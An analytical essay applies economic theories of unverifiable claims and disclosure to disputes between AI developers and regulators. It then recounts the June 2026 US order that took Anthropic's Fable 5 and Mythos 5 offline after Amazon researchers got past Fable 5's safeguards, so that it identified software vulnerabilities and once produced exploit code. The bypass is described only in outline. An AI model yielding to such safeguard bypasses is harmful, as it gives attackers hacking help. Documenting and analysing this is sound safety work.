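# Trust between AI developers and regulators when evidence is not shared

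## What a claim is worth when nobody can check it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and tell the public, in varying detail, what they found. Governments now test some of the same models, and some governments can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A company may say its model is safe enough to use while an agency says it is dangerous. If neither shares its evidence, nobody else, including customers, legislators, judges and other governments, can check either claim. A dispute of this kind broke out in June 2026, when a US government order took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

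Economists have studied the general form of this problem since about 1980. Most of their models concern a seller who knows more than a buyer, but the same reasoning applies to a company and its regulator. It gives a fairly exact account of how much weight an unchecked statement deserves and what would have to change for it to deserve more.

Here, a reassurance is a developer's statement that its model or safeguards are safe enough. An alarm is a government's claim, in a statement or order, that a model or product is dangerous. A shared record is evidence that both the developer and the regulator can inspect and test, whether or not the public can see it.

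### What each side holds

The developer has the model itself, so its staff can run it without protections, alter it, and repeat a test a thousand times, while an outsider using the finished product sees only what the protections let through. The developer also has the results of its internal tests and its usage logs, which record what people asked the model and what it answered. If somebody has tried to get instructions for a weapon from the model, the attempt is most likely to show up in the logs.

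Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. They also monitor use for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is called universal if it unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour and narrow if it unlocks only a specific kind.

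How much danger a jailbreak reveals depends on the capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what other available tools already allow. If it yields only what a search engine would have turned up, the safeguards have failed but nobody is much worse off. Measuring the capability gain requires a judgement about those other tools and about the person using them, so two honest experts can watch the same jailbreak work and disagree about how alarming it is.

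A government has different evidence. Its intelligence services may know who is trying to misuse a model. Its testers may use questions about weapons or computer intrusion that they cannot publish without helping an attacker. Third parties, such as security researchers or rival companies, may have sent it reports in confidence. In the United States the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

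Developers and governments can bring these stocks of evidence together in several ways. In joint testing, they examine the same system and compare results. In a classified briefing, officials present secret evidence to people with security clearance, who may not repeat it. An independent auditor from outside the company inspects its systems or claims and reports on them to others. Without such arrangements, each side knows things the other does not, and the public knows less than either. This differs a little from economists' usual model, in which only one party is informed, so the analysis here has to be done twice, once for the reassurance and once for the alarm.

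### Cheap talk

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most research on strategic communication into two camps. In one, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, the listener can verify nothing and the speaker can lie without direct penalty. The paper treats these as extremes, with most real communication somewhere between them. A company may face penalties for telling a regulator an outright falsehood, but it risks much less by calling its safeguards "robust", because nobody can say exactly what would make that claim false.

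Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what cheap talk can achieve. In their model, a sender who knows the value of some quantity sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and sends a truthful but vague message, which in effect reports only which interval the true value lies in.

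An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model's hazard is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the value. The regulator chooses how strict to be and wants strictness to equal the hazard. The developer wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than that, and each side considers being too strict as bad as being too lenient by the same amount. The regulator cannot rely on exact reports in this case. If it believed them, a developer with a hazard of 0.5 would report 0.4. If it learned to add 0.1 to each report, the developer would report 0.3, and each further correction would lead to a lower report.

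The developer can still credibly send two rough messages: "lower" for hazards under 0.7 and "higher" for hazards above it. The regulator responds with the average of the interval it hears, which is 0.35 for "lower" and 0.85 for "higher". A developer whose hazard is exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, halfway between those two responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Developers below 0.7 prefer to send "lower" and those above prefer "higher", so nobody gains by lying. This degree of conflict allows at most two messages. If the gap between what the two sides want grows to 0.25, even these stop being credible, and the regulator learns nothing from the developer.

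According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if sender and receiver want the same thing, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium gives both of them the same payoff as meaningless babble would.

An AI developer's reassurance should rule out some of the worst cases but be nearly useless for telling a moderate risk from a small one. Most companies that knew their model would cause a disaster would have strong reasons of their own to hold it back, from lawsuits to the loss of customers. Their interests overlap with the regulator's when the hazard is severe or negligible, but diverge when it is real but uncertain and the revenue is assured. If a company wanted its model on the market whatever the hazard, it would always use the phrase that made the regulator most lenient, so the phrase would carry no information.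 The same limits apply to a regulator's alarm, because an agency has no wish to ban harmless products but may well prefer more caution than the evidence would justify if harms and benefits were weighed neutrally.

### When silence counts as bad news

Listeners can learn far more when the speaker can prove what it discloses. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or make a vague statement such as "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the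 box is empty.

The seller foresees this and discloses the exact number. Economists call the result unravelling. The owner of the fullest box discloses its contents to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average among those who stay silent, so the owner of the next fullest box has a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the emptiest box. This happens without a law requiring disclosure, even when the seller has a monopoly.

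*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result in what Milgrom called a persuasion game, and one of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. His salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect withholding, the decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very unfavourable. The interested party's best reply is to disclose everything.

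If this result held for AI, a regulator would only need to ask a developer for information, treat every gap in the answer as an admission, and wait. The public could likewise assume that a government that raises an alarm without showing evidence has none. People in disputes about AI do reason this way about both developers and governments. Whether that reasoning is justified depends on three conditions that Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter set out in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*: both parties interpret the information in the same way, the audience knows that the speaker has it, and the speaker can communicate it credibly and without cost. Each of these is doubtful for AI models.

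The most obvious problem is credibility. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our safeguards are strong" is vague in the same way. "Our classifier blocked all but three of these 10,000 prompts" is specific enough to check, but only by someone who can see the prompts and run them again. Interpretation is also a problem, since the argument over capability gain shows that two readings of the same test can differ widely.

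### Costs, and doubts about whether evidence exists

Disclosing the details that matter in AI safety is rarely harmless. Publishing a working jailbreak shows others how to carry it out, and an account of how an agency learned of a plot may expose the informant. Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure costs in 1983. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the finding that when disclosure has a fixed cost, a firm discloses only above a certain quality, and that threshold rises with the cost.

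Suppose a seller is equally likely to have any number of apples from 0 to 100, and proving the count costs the price of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 then keep quiet. Buyers know this, so they pay a silent seller for ten apples, the average for that group. A seller with exactly 20 would make the same amount by disclosing, after paying for the proof. Since sellers with 19 apples and sellers with none both keep quiet, buyers cannot tell them apart. In a later paper, also in Richarson's summary, Verrecchia found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. This is some reason to prefer exact tests to general assessments, apart from the question of who gets to see them.

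Doubt about whether the evidence exists does even more damage. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business itself, such as a forecast of annual earnings. One reason in his model, as Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter present it, is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information. Managers with good news disclose it, so those with bad news stay silent and shareholders cannot distinguish them from managers with no news.

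Return to the apples and drop the cost, but suppose that one seller in four has not counted and cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer treat silence as an empty box, since it may come from an honest seller who does not know. The equilibrium threshold works out at one third of the range: sellers who have counted more than about 33 apples disclose, and the rest hide. Half of all sellers end up silent, and half of those silent sellers are concealing a bad count. Even if only one seller in a hundred has failed to count, sellers with fewer than about nine apples can still hide.[^]

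Both sides of an AI dispute can hide weak or unfavourable evidence by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell why they are silent. A developer that publishes no test of whether its model helps with biological weapons may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. An agency that declines to show its evidence may have a file it cannot release, or a thin one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling, the process by which suspicion of silence pushes speakers to disclose, stops working when the audience is unsure both of the facts and of what the speaker knows about them.

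A legal duty to disclose does not fully solve this problem, because a company can only disclose what it knows. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter let managers decide whether to pay for information about their firm's risks, and found that mandatory disclosure may not increase the amount disclosed. Requiring developers to publish their dangerous-capability tests, without specifying which tests they must run, could have the same problem.

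### What people do in the laboratory

All these models assume that the audience reasons well about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld closely tracked what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

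The receivers were largely at fault. Many were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on the accuracy of their guesses. In the apple example (the figures are again invented), if buyers assume that a silent seller's box holds 30 apples, every seller with fewer than 30 will stay silent, and their boxes will hold 15 on average. Buyers will then pay on average twice what the boxes are worth, and sellers only have to notice how buyers behave to benefit.

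A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That advice is hard to follow for AI. In a laboratory study, experimenters can tell receivers the right answer after every round, but serious disputes over AI models are few, and the right answer may never come out.

### A worked example

Suppose a listener hears a developer's reassurance and a government's alarm about the same model. How worried should the listener be? In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw before either party speaks. The developer issues a reassurance in 95% of cases without a flaw and in 80% of cases with one. The government raises an alarm in 40% of cases without a flaw and in 90% of cases with one.

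Among 10,000 such models, 1,000 would have the flaw, and the listener would hear both statements about 720 of them (80% of 90%). The listener would also hear both about 3,420 of the 9,000 sound models (95% of 40%). A model that receives both statements therefore has about a 17% chance of being flawed (720 out of 4,140).

This calculation generously assumes that the two statements are independent, given whether the flaw exists. If the company denies every alarm, its denial is no evidence either way, and the figure would be 20%, the same as for the alarm alone.

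If both sides put the chance of a serious flaw at 17%, they can still disagree about what to do. The government would withdraw a model once that chance reached 10%, and the company only at 50%. These thresholds depend on how bad each possible mistake is. The break-even point is 10% if missing a real flaw is nine times as bad as withdrawing a sound model, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. At 17%, the government withdraws the model and the company objects, even though they started from the same 10% estimate, heard the same statements and made no arithmetic errors. They would disagree at any figure between their two thresholds.

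Next, the two sides get a test that both can inspect. It catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Among the 4,140 models, it flags 648 flawed ones and 171 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 79% chance of being flawed. That chance falls to about 2% for a model that passes, since the test passes 72 flawed models and 3,249 sound ones.

| What the listener knows | Chance of a serious flaw |
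|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting estimate | 10% |
| Reassurance only | 9% |
| Alarm only | 20% |
| Both | 17% |
| Both, and the shared test finds a flaw | 79% |
| Both, and the shared test finds none | 2% |

At 79% both sides would withdraw the model, and at 2% neither would. They still weigh the two mistakes as differently as before, but the evidence is now strong enough that they reach the same decision.

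A weak test would not be enough. If a test catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound models, a positive result raises the probability of a flaw to 39% and a negative result lowers it to just under 10%, so even a positive result would not change either side's position. The two sides also have to share the test. If the agency runs it alone and announces the result, the company will discount it as it does the agency's other warnings.

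### Who pays for which mistake

The thresholds in the example were invented, but there is good reason to expect such a gap. If an agency approves a model and somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe, the officials who approved it will have to answer for it. If they withdraw a sound model, the harm falls on the company, which loses revenue and perhaps customers to its rivals, and on users who had built their work around the model. Few of those users will know whether the withdrawal was necessary.

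The company is in nearly the opposite position. It bears the full loss from a false alarm immediately. A missed danger would also hurt it, through damages and lost reputation, but a company cannot lose more than it has, and the public bears the remaining harm. These incentives vary. A government worried about falling behind a foreign rival may be slow to raise an alarm, and a company that sells mainly on its reputation for caution may withdraw a model early.

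Grossman considered a remedy for cases where nobody can verify quality directly. The seller guarantees the product against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers infer that a seller who won't offer the full guarantee has a poor product. This works only if the chance of a breakdown depends on quality alone, which isn't true of AI. Whether a flawed model leads to disaster also depends on who finds the flaw, and investigators may be unable to trace the harm back to the model. Even if they can, the company can't pay more than it is worth, whatever it promised.

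The remaining option is to show the evidence, but each side can have honest reasons to refuse. A developer's logs contain its users' private conversations, and its test reports may explain how to defeat its safeguards. If an agency hands over its secret test questions, developers may train later models on them, which would spoil the test. The agency may also have promised a source anonymity. But a company hiding an embarrassing result or an agency hiding a weak case would give the same reasons.

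Repetition makes this worse, because listeners learn so little from unverified claims. If a government orders a model offline and no attack follows, the order may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. If the model stays up and no attack comes to light, the developer may have been right or lucky, or the attack may have gone unnoticed. After several such episodes, listeners still do not know how often either side was correct, and suspicion can grow without any new evidence of error.

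In the worked example, an alarm alone raises listeners' estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to 20% if they think the government raises alarms over 40% of sound models, but only to 11% if they come to think the figure is 80%. If they come to believe that the developer gives reassurances just as often when there is a flaw as when there isn't, a reassurance does not change their estimate. Distrust also gives an agency less reason to consult a company before issuing an order, and gives a company that thinks alarms are politically motivated less reason to hand over its logs.

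## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both use the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to anyone. On Friday, 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either.

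Most of what the public knows about that week comes from Anthropic and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The two sides disagree about what the government asked for beforehand and how dangerous the discovery that prompted the order was.

### What each side knew at the release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, based the company's reassurance on tests by the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. They had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it had made clear at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Finding one would therefore not have proved the reassurance false, though it might have shown that the reassurance covered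 too little.

The government had therefore had a chance to examine the product. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and claimed explicit approval. The Commerce Department's own testing had found no significant concerns, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

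Some officials had a separate concern about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. Still, part of the government now distrusted Anthropic's control over access, regardless of what the safeguard tests had shown.

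### Amazon's finding, 11 June

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers. In its launch notice for Fable 5, Amazon promised "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". Within two days, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities in a case where the model's safeguards should have stopped it.

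Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he reached the same day. This version comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, who added that Jassy had stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

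Another person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. A warning Amazon had volunteered would deserve somewhat more weight, because a company that goes out of its way to damage its own investment probably believes what it says. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe what they had found. Their calls would strengthen the alarm considerably if they had found the bypass independently, but would add almost nothing if they were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's report.

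### The calls and the letter, 12 June

*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico story, gives the fullest account of Friday. Bessent, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met that morning, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said that the request came at about noon and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes.

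Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. Bessent and Cairncross urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the problem. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment. A senior White House official recalled Bessent telling Amodei that this was a "bad decision".

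The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and, by Anthropic's account, contained no specific details of the national security concern. At that point, neither side had the other's analysis. The government had a document from Amazon and perhaps a view from the NSA. Anthropic had its own test results and usage logs, and had read a report it believed was behind the order.

The logs could have mattered a great deal, because Anthropic could presumably have searched them for other people using Amazon's technique. It had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic did not say whether it had searched the logs, either in its statement that night or in the longer account it published on 30 June.

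### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use under the Export Administration Regulations to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not make such letters public. This one became public only because reporters obtained it, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

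The regulations also cover some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in a Texas office is treated as exporting it to India.

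The letter applied this rule to the models. Anthropic would now need a licence before a French student in Boston could use Fable 5, just as it would for a user in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built its models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that such software might automatically send a request on behalf of a foreign employee whom Anthropic never saw. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to exclude every foreigner was to shut off access for all users.

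The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A complete shutdown may have been the aim. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the controls were meant to get the models removed from public access. If so, the nationality rule gave the government a convenient way to achieve a recall, for which it had no more direct procedure.

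It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, and in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

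The government could reply that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own system on the answers, so access might eventually transfer much of the technology. Rozenshtein also suggested that an individual answer could qualify as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. He considered the legal basis plausible, but a specialist at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "very shaky".

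Reporters who saw the letter differ on whether it gave a reason. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn, reported that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right, because the regulation lets the department act where it finds an unacceptable risk of that kind, and Lutnick cited the risk and the legal authority without giving Anthropic the supporting facts.

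### The talks of 15 June

Over the weekend Lutnick and Cairncross spoke several times with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. On Monday, 15 June, the company's technical staff met officials in Washington. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) lists Anthropic's head of safeguards, its lead security researcher and a member of the team that tests its models by attacking them. Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, attended for the government. Anthropic gave a presentation on its safeguards.

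The meetings ended with the order still in force. Three people briefed on the talks told WIRED for *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) that the administration still believed users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic still thought these concerns were overblown. One of the three said the Commerce Department was willing to bring Fable 5 back, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak problem.

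It was unclear whether that condition required Anthropic to block only the technique Amazon had found or every jailbreak. Anthropic could block that technique, but it had already said that it didn't expect any developer to be able to block every jailbreak. If officials meant every jailbreak, no model on the market could have met the condition. A senior White House official told Politico that the speed of a settlement was "up to Anthropic", which did not clarify what the company had to show.

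Reports conflict even on who attended. WIRED's source said Cairncross did not take part, but a Reuters source said he did. The two sides reached a settlement later in June, after testing the safeguards together.

### Two accounts of Friday

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had until recently been the White House's AI adviser, gave the clearest public account of the government's case in a post on Saturday. He said he had spoken to many people inside and outside the administration, so his account was partly second-hand. The table compares his and the officials' claims with those from Anthropic's side.

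| Point in dispute | Government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | A senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had begged for hours and that controls were a "last resort" | A person close to the company told them that the White House set a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation |
| Amodei's response | Sacks said that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A person briefed on his conversations told the Philadelphia Inquirer's source, the New York Times, that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns |
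| Evidence | A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that they had "proof" | Anthropic said that it had received only "verbal evidence" and a letter without specifics |
| What the bypass gave access to | Sacks, as quoted by Rozenshtein, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Anthropic said that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities |

The two accounts of the timing conflict less than they seem to. Sources on Anthropic's side put the 90-minute ultimatum at 1 pm or 1:15 pm, and the letter came about four hours later, so officials could have set a deadline and then kept arguing well past it. An official's claim to Axios that the government had spoken with Anthropic for hours "early Friday" is harder to reconcile, because other officials said they had trouble reaching Amodei at first. It remains disputed whether anyone offered Anthropic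 an alternative to withdrawal, such as a temporary restriction while both sides tested the bypass. A recording or minutes would settle this, but neither is public.

The NSA's role is less clear. WIRED reported that the White House asked the agency to help review the vulnerabilities, and that the administration acted after the agency confirmed the safeguards could be removed. But people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. The agency may have given a technical opinion without helping to choose the remedy, or one set of sources may have been wrong.

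Even a firm opinion from the NSA would have left the main dispute open. Anthropic accepted that the technique got past the safeguard but denied that this produced any real capability gain, arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. To test that claim, the NSA would have had to run the same tasks on those models and compare the results. No official has said publicly that it did.

Anthropic knew more about the government's evidence than the phrase "verbal evidence" might suggest. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it probably knew the underlying finding as well as the government did. But it didn't have confirmation that this report was the whole case, or the government's reasons for thinking the finding was serious. A company can't rebut an assessment it hasn't seen, and Anthropic had no way of knowing whether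 officials also had intelligence about a particular attacker.

### What Anthropic added on 30 June

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It named Amazon as the source of the report, which it had not done on 12 June. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned the working exploit code. It described "minor vulnerabilities" that appeared "relatively simple", and said that the disclosed jailbreaks gave either benign answers or minor findings with no uplift specific to Mythos. Finding a weakness is routine defensive work, but an official reading Amazon's report would have had more reason to worry about working exploit code. Anthropic may have regarded the code as one of the minor findings, or may not yet have examined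 it closely. Either way, the omission favoured Anthropic, and economists expect this sort of selective disclosure from an interested party whose audience cannot see the underlying document.

The second account also contains much better evidence for Anthropic's position. On 12 June, Anthropic named only one competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as having comparable ability. By 30 June it had tested eight other models on the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller and older systems, and all eight produced the same result. It also named three less capable models that could find every vulnerability in the report that Fable 5 had found. If those results are right, the bypass added almost no capability.

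They are also specific enough that anyone with Amazon's materials could check them by running the same models. The public does not have those materials, but Amazon and the government do, and Anthropic said it had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with both. Publishing a false claim that two well-informed parties could refute would have been reckless, so the second statement is more credible than the first.

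Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a slightly misjudged request is still unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic explained the failure by saying that Amazon's technique had unblocked one behaviour within this margin. The design is reasonable, but it makes outside findings difficult to interpret. Anyone who sees a blocked behaviour become available will naturally assume that Anthropic had blocked it because it was dangerous.

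### One outside reader

Anthropic had privately given the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She helped create the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

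Moussouris called the order "misguided" and concluded that the researchers had not meaningfully bypassed the safeguards. They had tested the models on public code with known vulnerabilities and on new code they had planted flaws in, and had obtained scripts for testing repairs, partly by doing the work themselves. Defenders do this kind of work every day. She thought that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software, and that foreign models beyond the reach of US export law would soon match it anyway.

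Moussouris's description and Anthropic's later one may refer to the same code. A script that checks whether a repair works often has to attempt the attack the repair is meant to stop, so one reader can reasonably call it a test and another an exploit. The right label depends on who runs the script and against what. This may be part of why Amazon and Moussouris drew such different conclusions from the same work.

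Her opinion deserves more weight than another statement from Anthropic. She has a professional reputation to lose, and she gave technical reasons that other experts could contest if the report were published. But she already had views on the issue before she read it. She had spent years helping to win exemptions for defensive work from an international agreement on export controls, and she saw the same mistake here. She did not say she had seen any analysis by the NSA or CAISI, or that she had rerun the experiments.

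Another weakness is how she came to read the report. In an invented example, listeners think there is a 20% chance that the report shows something serious, and an expert would clear a harmless report 95% of the time and a serious one 20% of the time. If one expert, chosen in advance, clears the report, the chance falls to 5%. If the company can instead consult up to three experts separately and publicise the first favourable answer, that answer lowers the chance only to about 11%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out, so they have to discount a review that may be perfectly honest. An expert chosen by both sides, who had also read the government's analysis, could have given much the same opinion and been much more persuasive to doubtful readers.

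Several government officials gave her some support, telling the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 also had the abilities it highlighted. The officials were anonymous, but they were contradicting their own administration's position, so they are harder to dismiss as partisans of Anthropic.

### The security experts' letter

On Sunday, 14 June, security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it. Early reports counted about 80 signatures, and by Tuesday Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150.

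The signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said the finding amounted to secure code review, which any model meant to write safe software must be able to do, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and a Chinese model with downloadable weights could do the same. They argued that taking Fable 5 away would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, as quoted by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

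Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading the report, so their opinion of what Amazon had found was second-hand, and another 70 names did little to strengthen it. Their comparison with other models is stronger evidence, because many of them used those models every day and did not need Amazon's report to know what the models could do. That comparison bears directly on capability gain, but it is a general judgement about a class of tasks and could have missed something unusual in this case.

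### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic itself had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 gave the public the same underlying model, with safeguards as the main barrier. Two days after launch, officials heard that researchers at a major technology company had got through part of that barrier. By Friday afternoon, officials could not know whether the gap was as narrow as Anthropic claimed. If one team had found it so quickly, hostile intelligence services with more people and more motivation might find it too, or find something worse.

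The possible mistakes also differed in how easily the government could undo them. It could restore a withdrawn model within weeks, as it later did, but it could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid, or take back what an attacker had learned about a vulnerability. Officials who weighed the mistakes that way had reason to issue the order even if they saw only a fair chance that Anthropic was wrong.

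Officials may also have had a concern unrelated to the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards shows little about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design and goes only to vetted users, but a suspected leak to China would be a good reason to restrict it. The suspicion would also fit Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence. If it rested on secret sources, officials may have been unable to tell Anthropic about it, and the company would have spent Friday afternoon rebutting only part of the case against it.

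The case for acting quickly still has a serious gap. If GPT-5.5 could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do, an attacker who lost access on Friday night could switch to it. The withdrawal would reduce the danger only if Fable 5 could do something GPT-5.5 couldn't. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. That may be true of the full Mythos model, but it doesn't show that Amazon's technique had unlocked Mythos-level abilities in Fable 5. A few hours of testing the same tasks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would have helped show whether Fable 5 offered more, and the government apparently had Amazon's document by Thursday night.

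Urgency also doesn't explain why officials gave Anthropic so little detail. Anthropic already had a report on the technique and was the only party that could block it. Officials might have had to protect a source on Chinese access, but confirming which report they were relying on would have revealed nothing new to an attacker.

### The evidence that has not come out

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's analysis appears to have become public. On the eve of the relaunch, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the safeguards' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She added that her company's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards. She did not describe the original finding or say whether it had justified the order.

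On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind his decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the developer had received the factual basis for the concern. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

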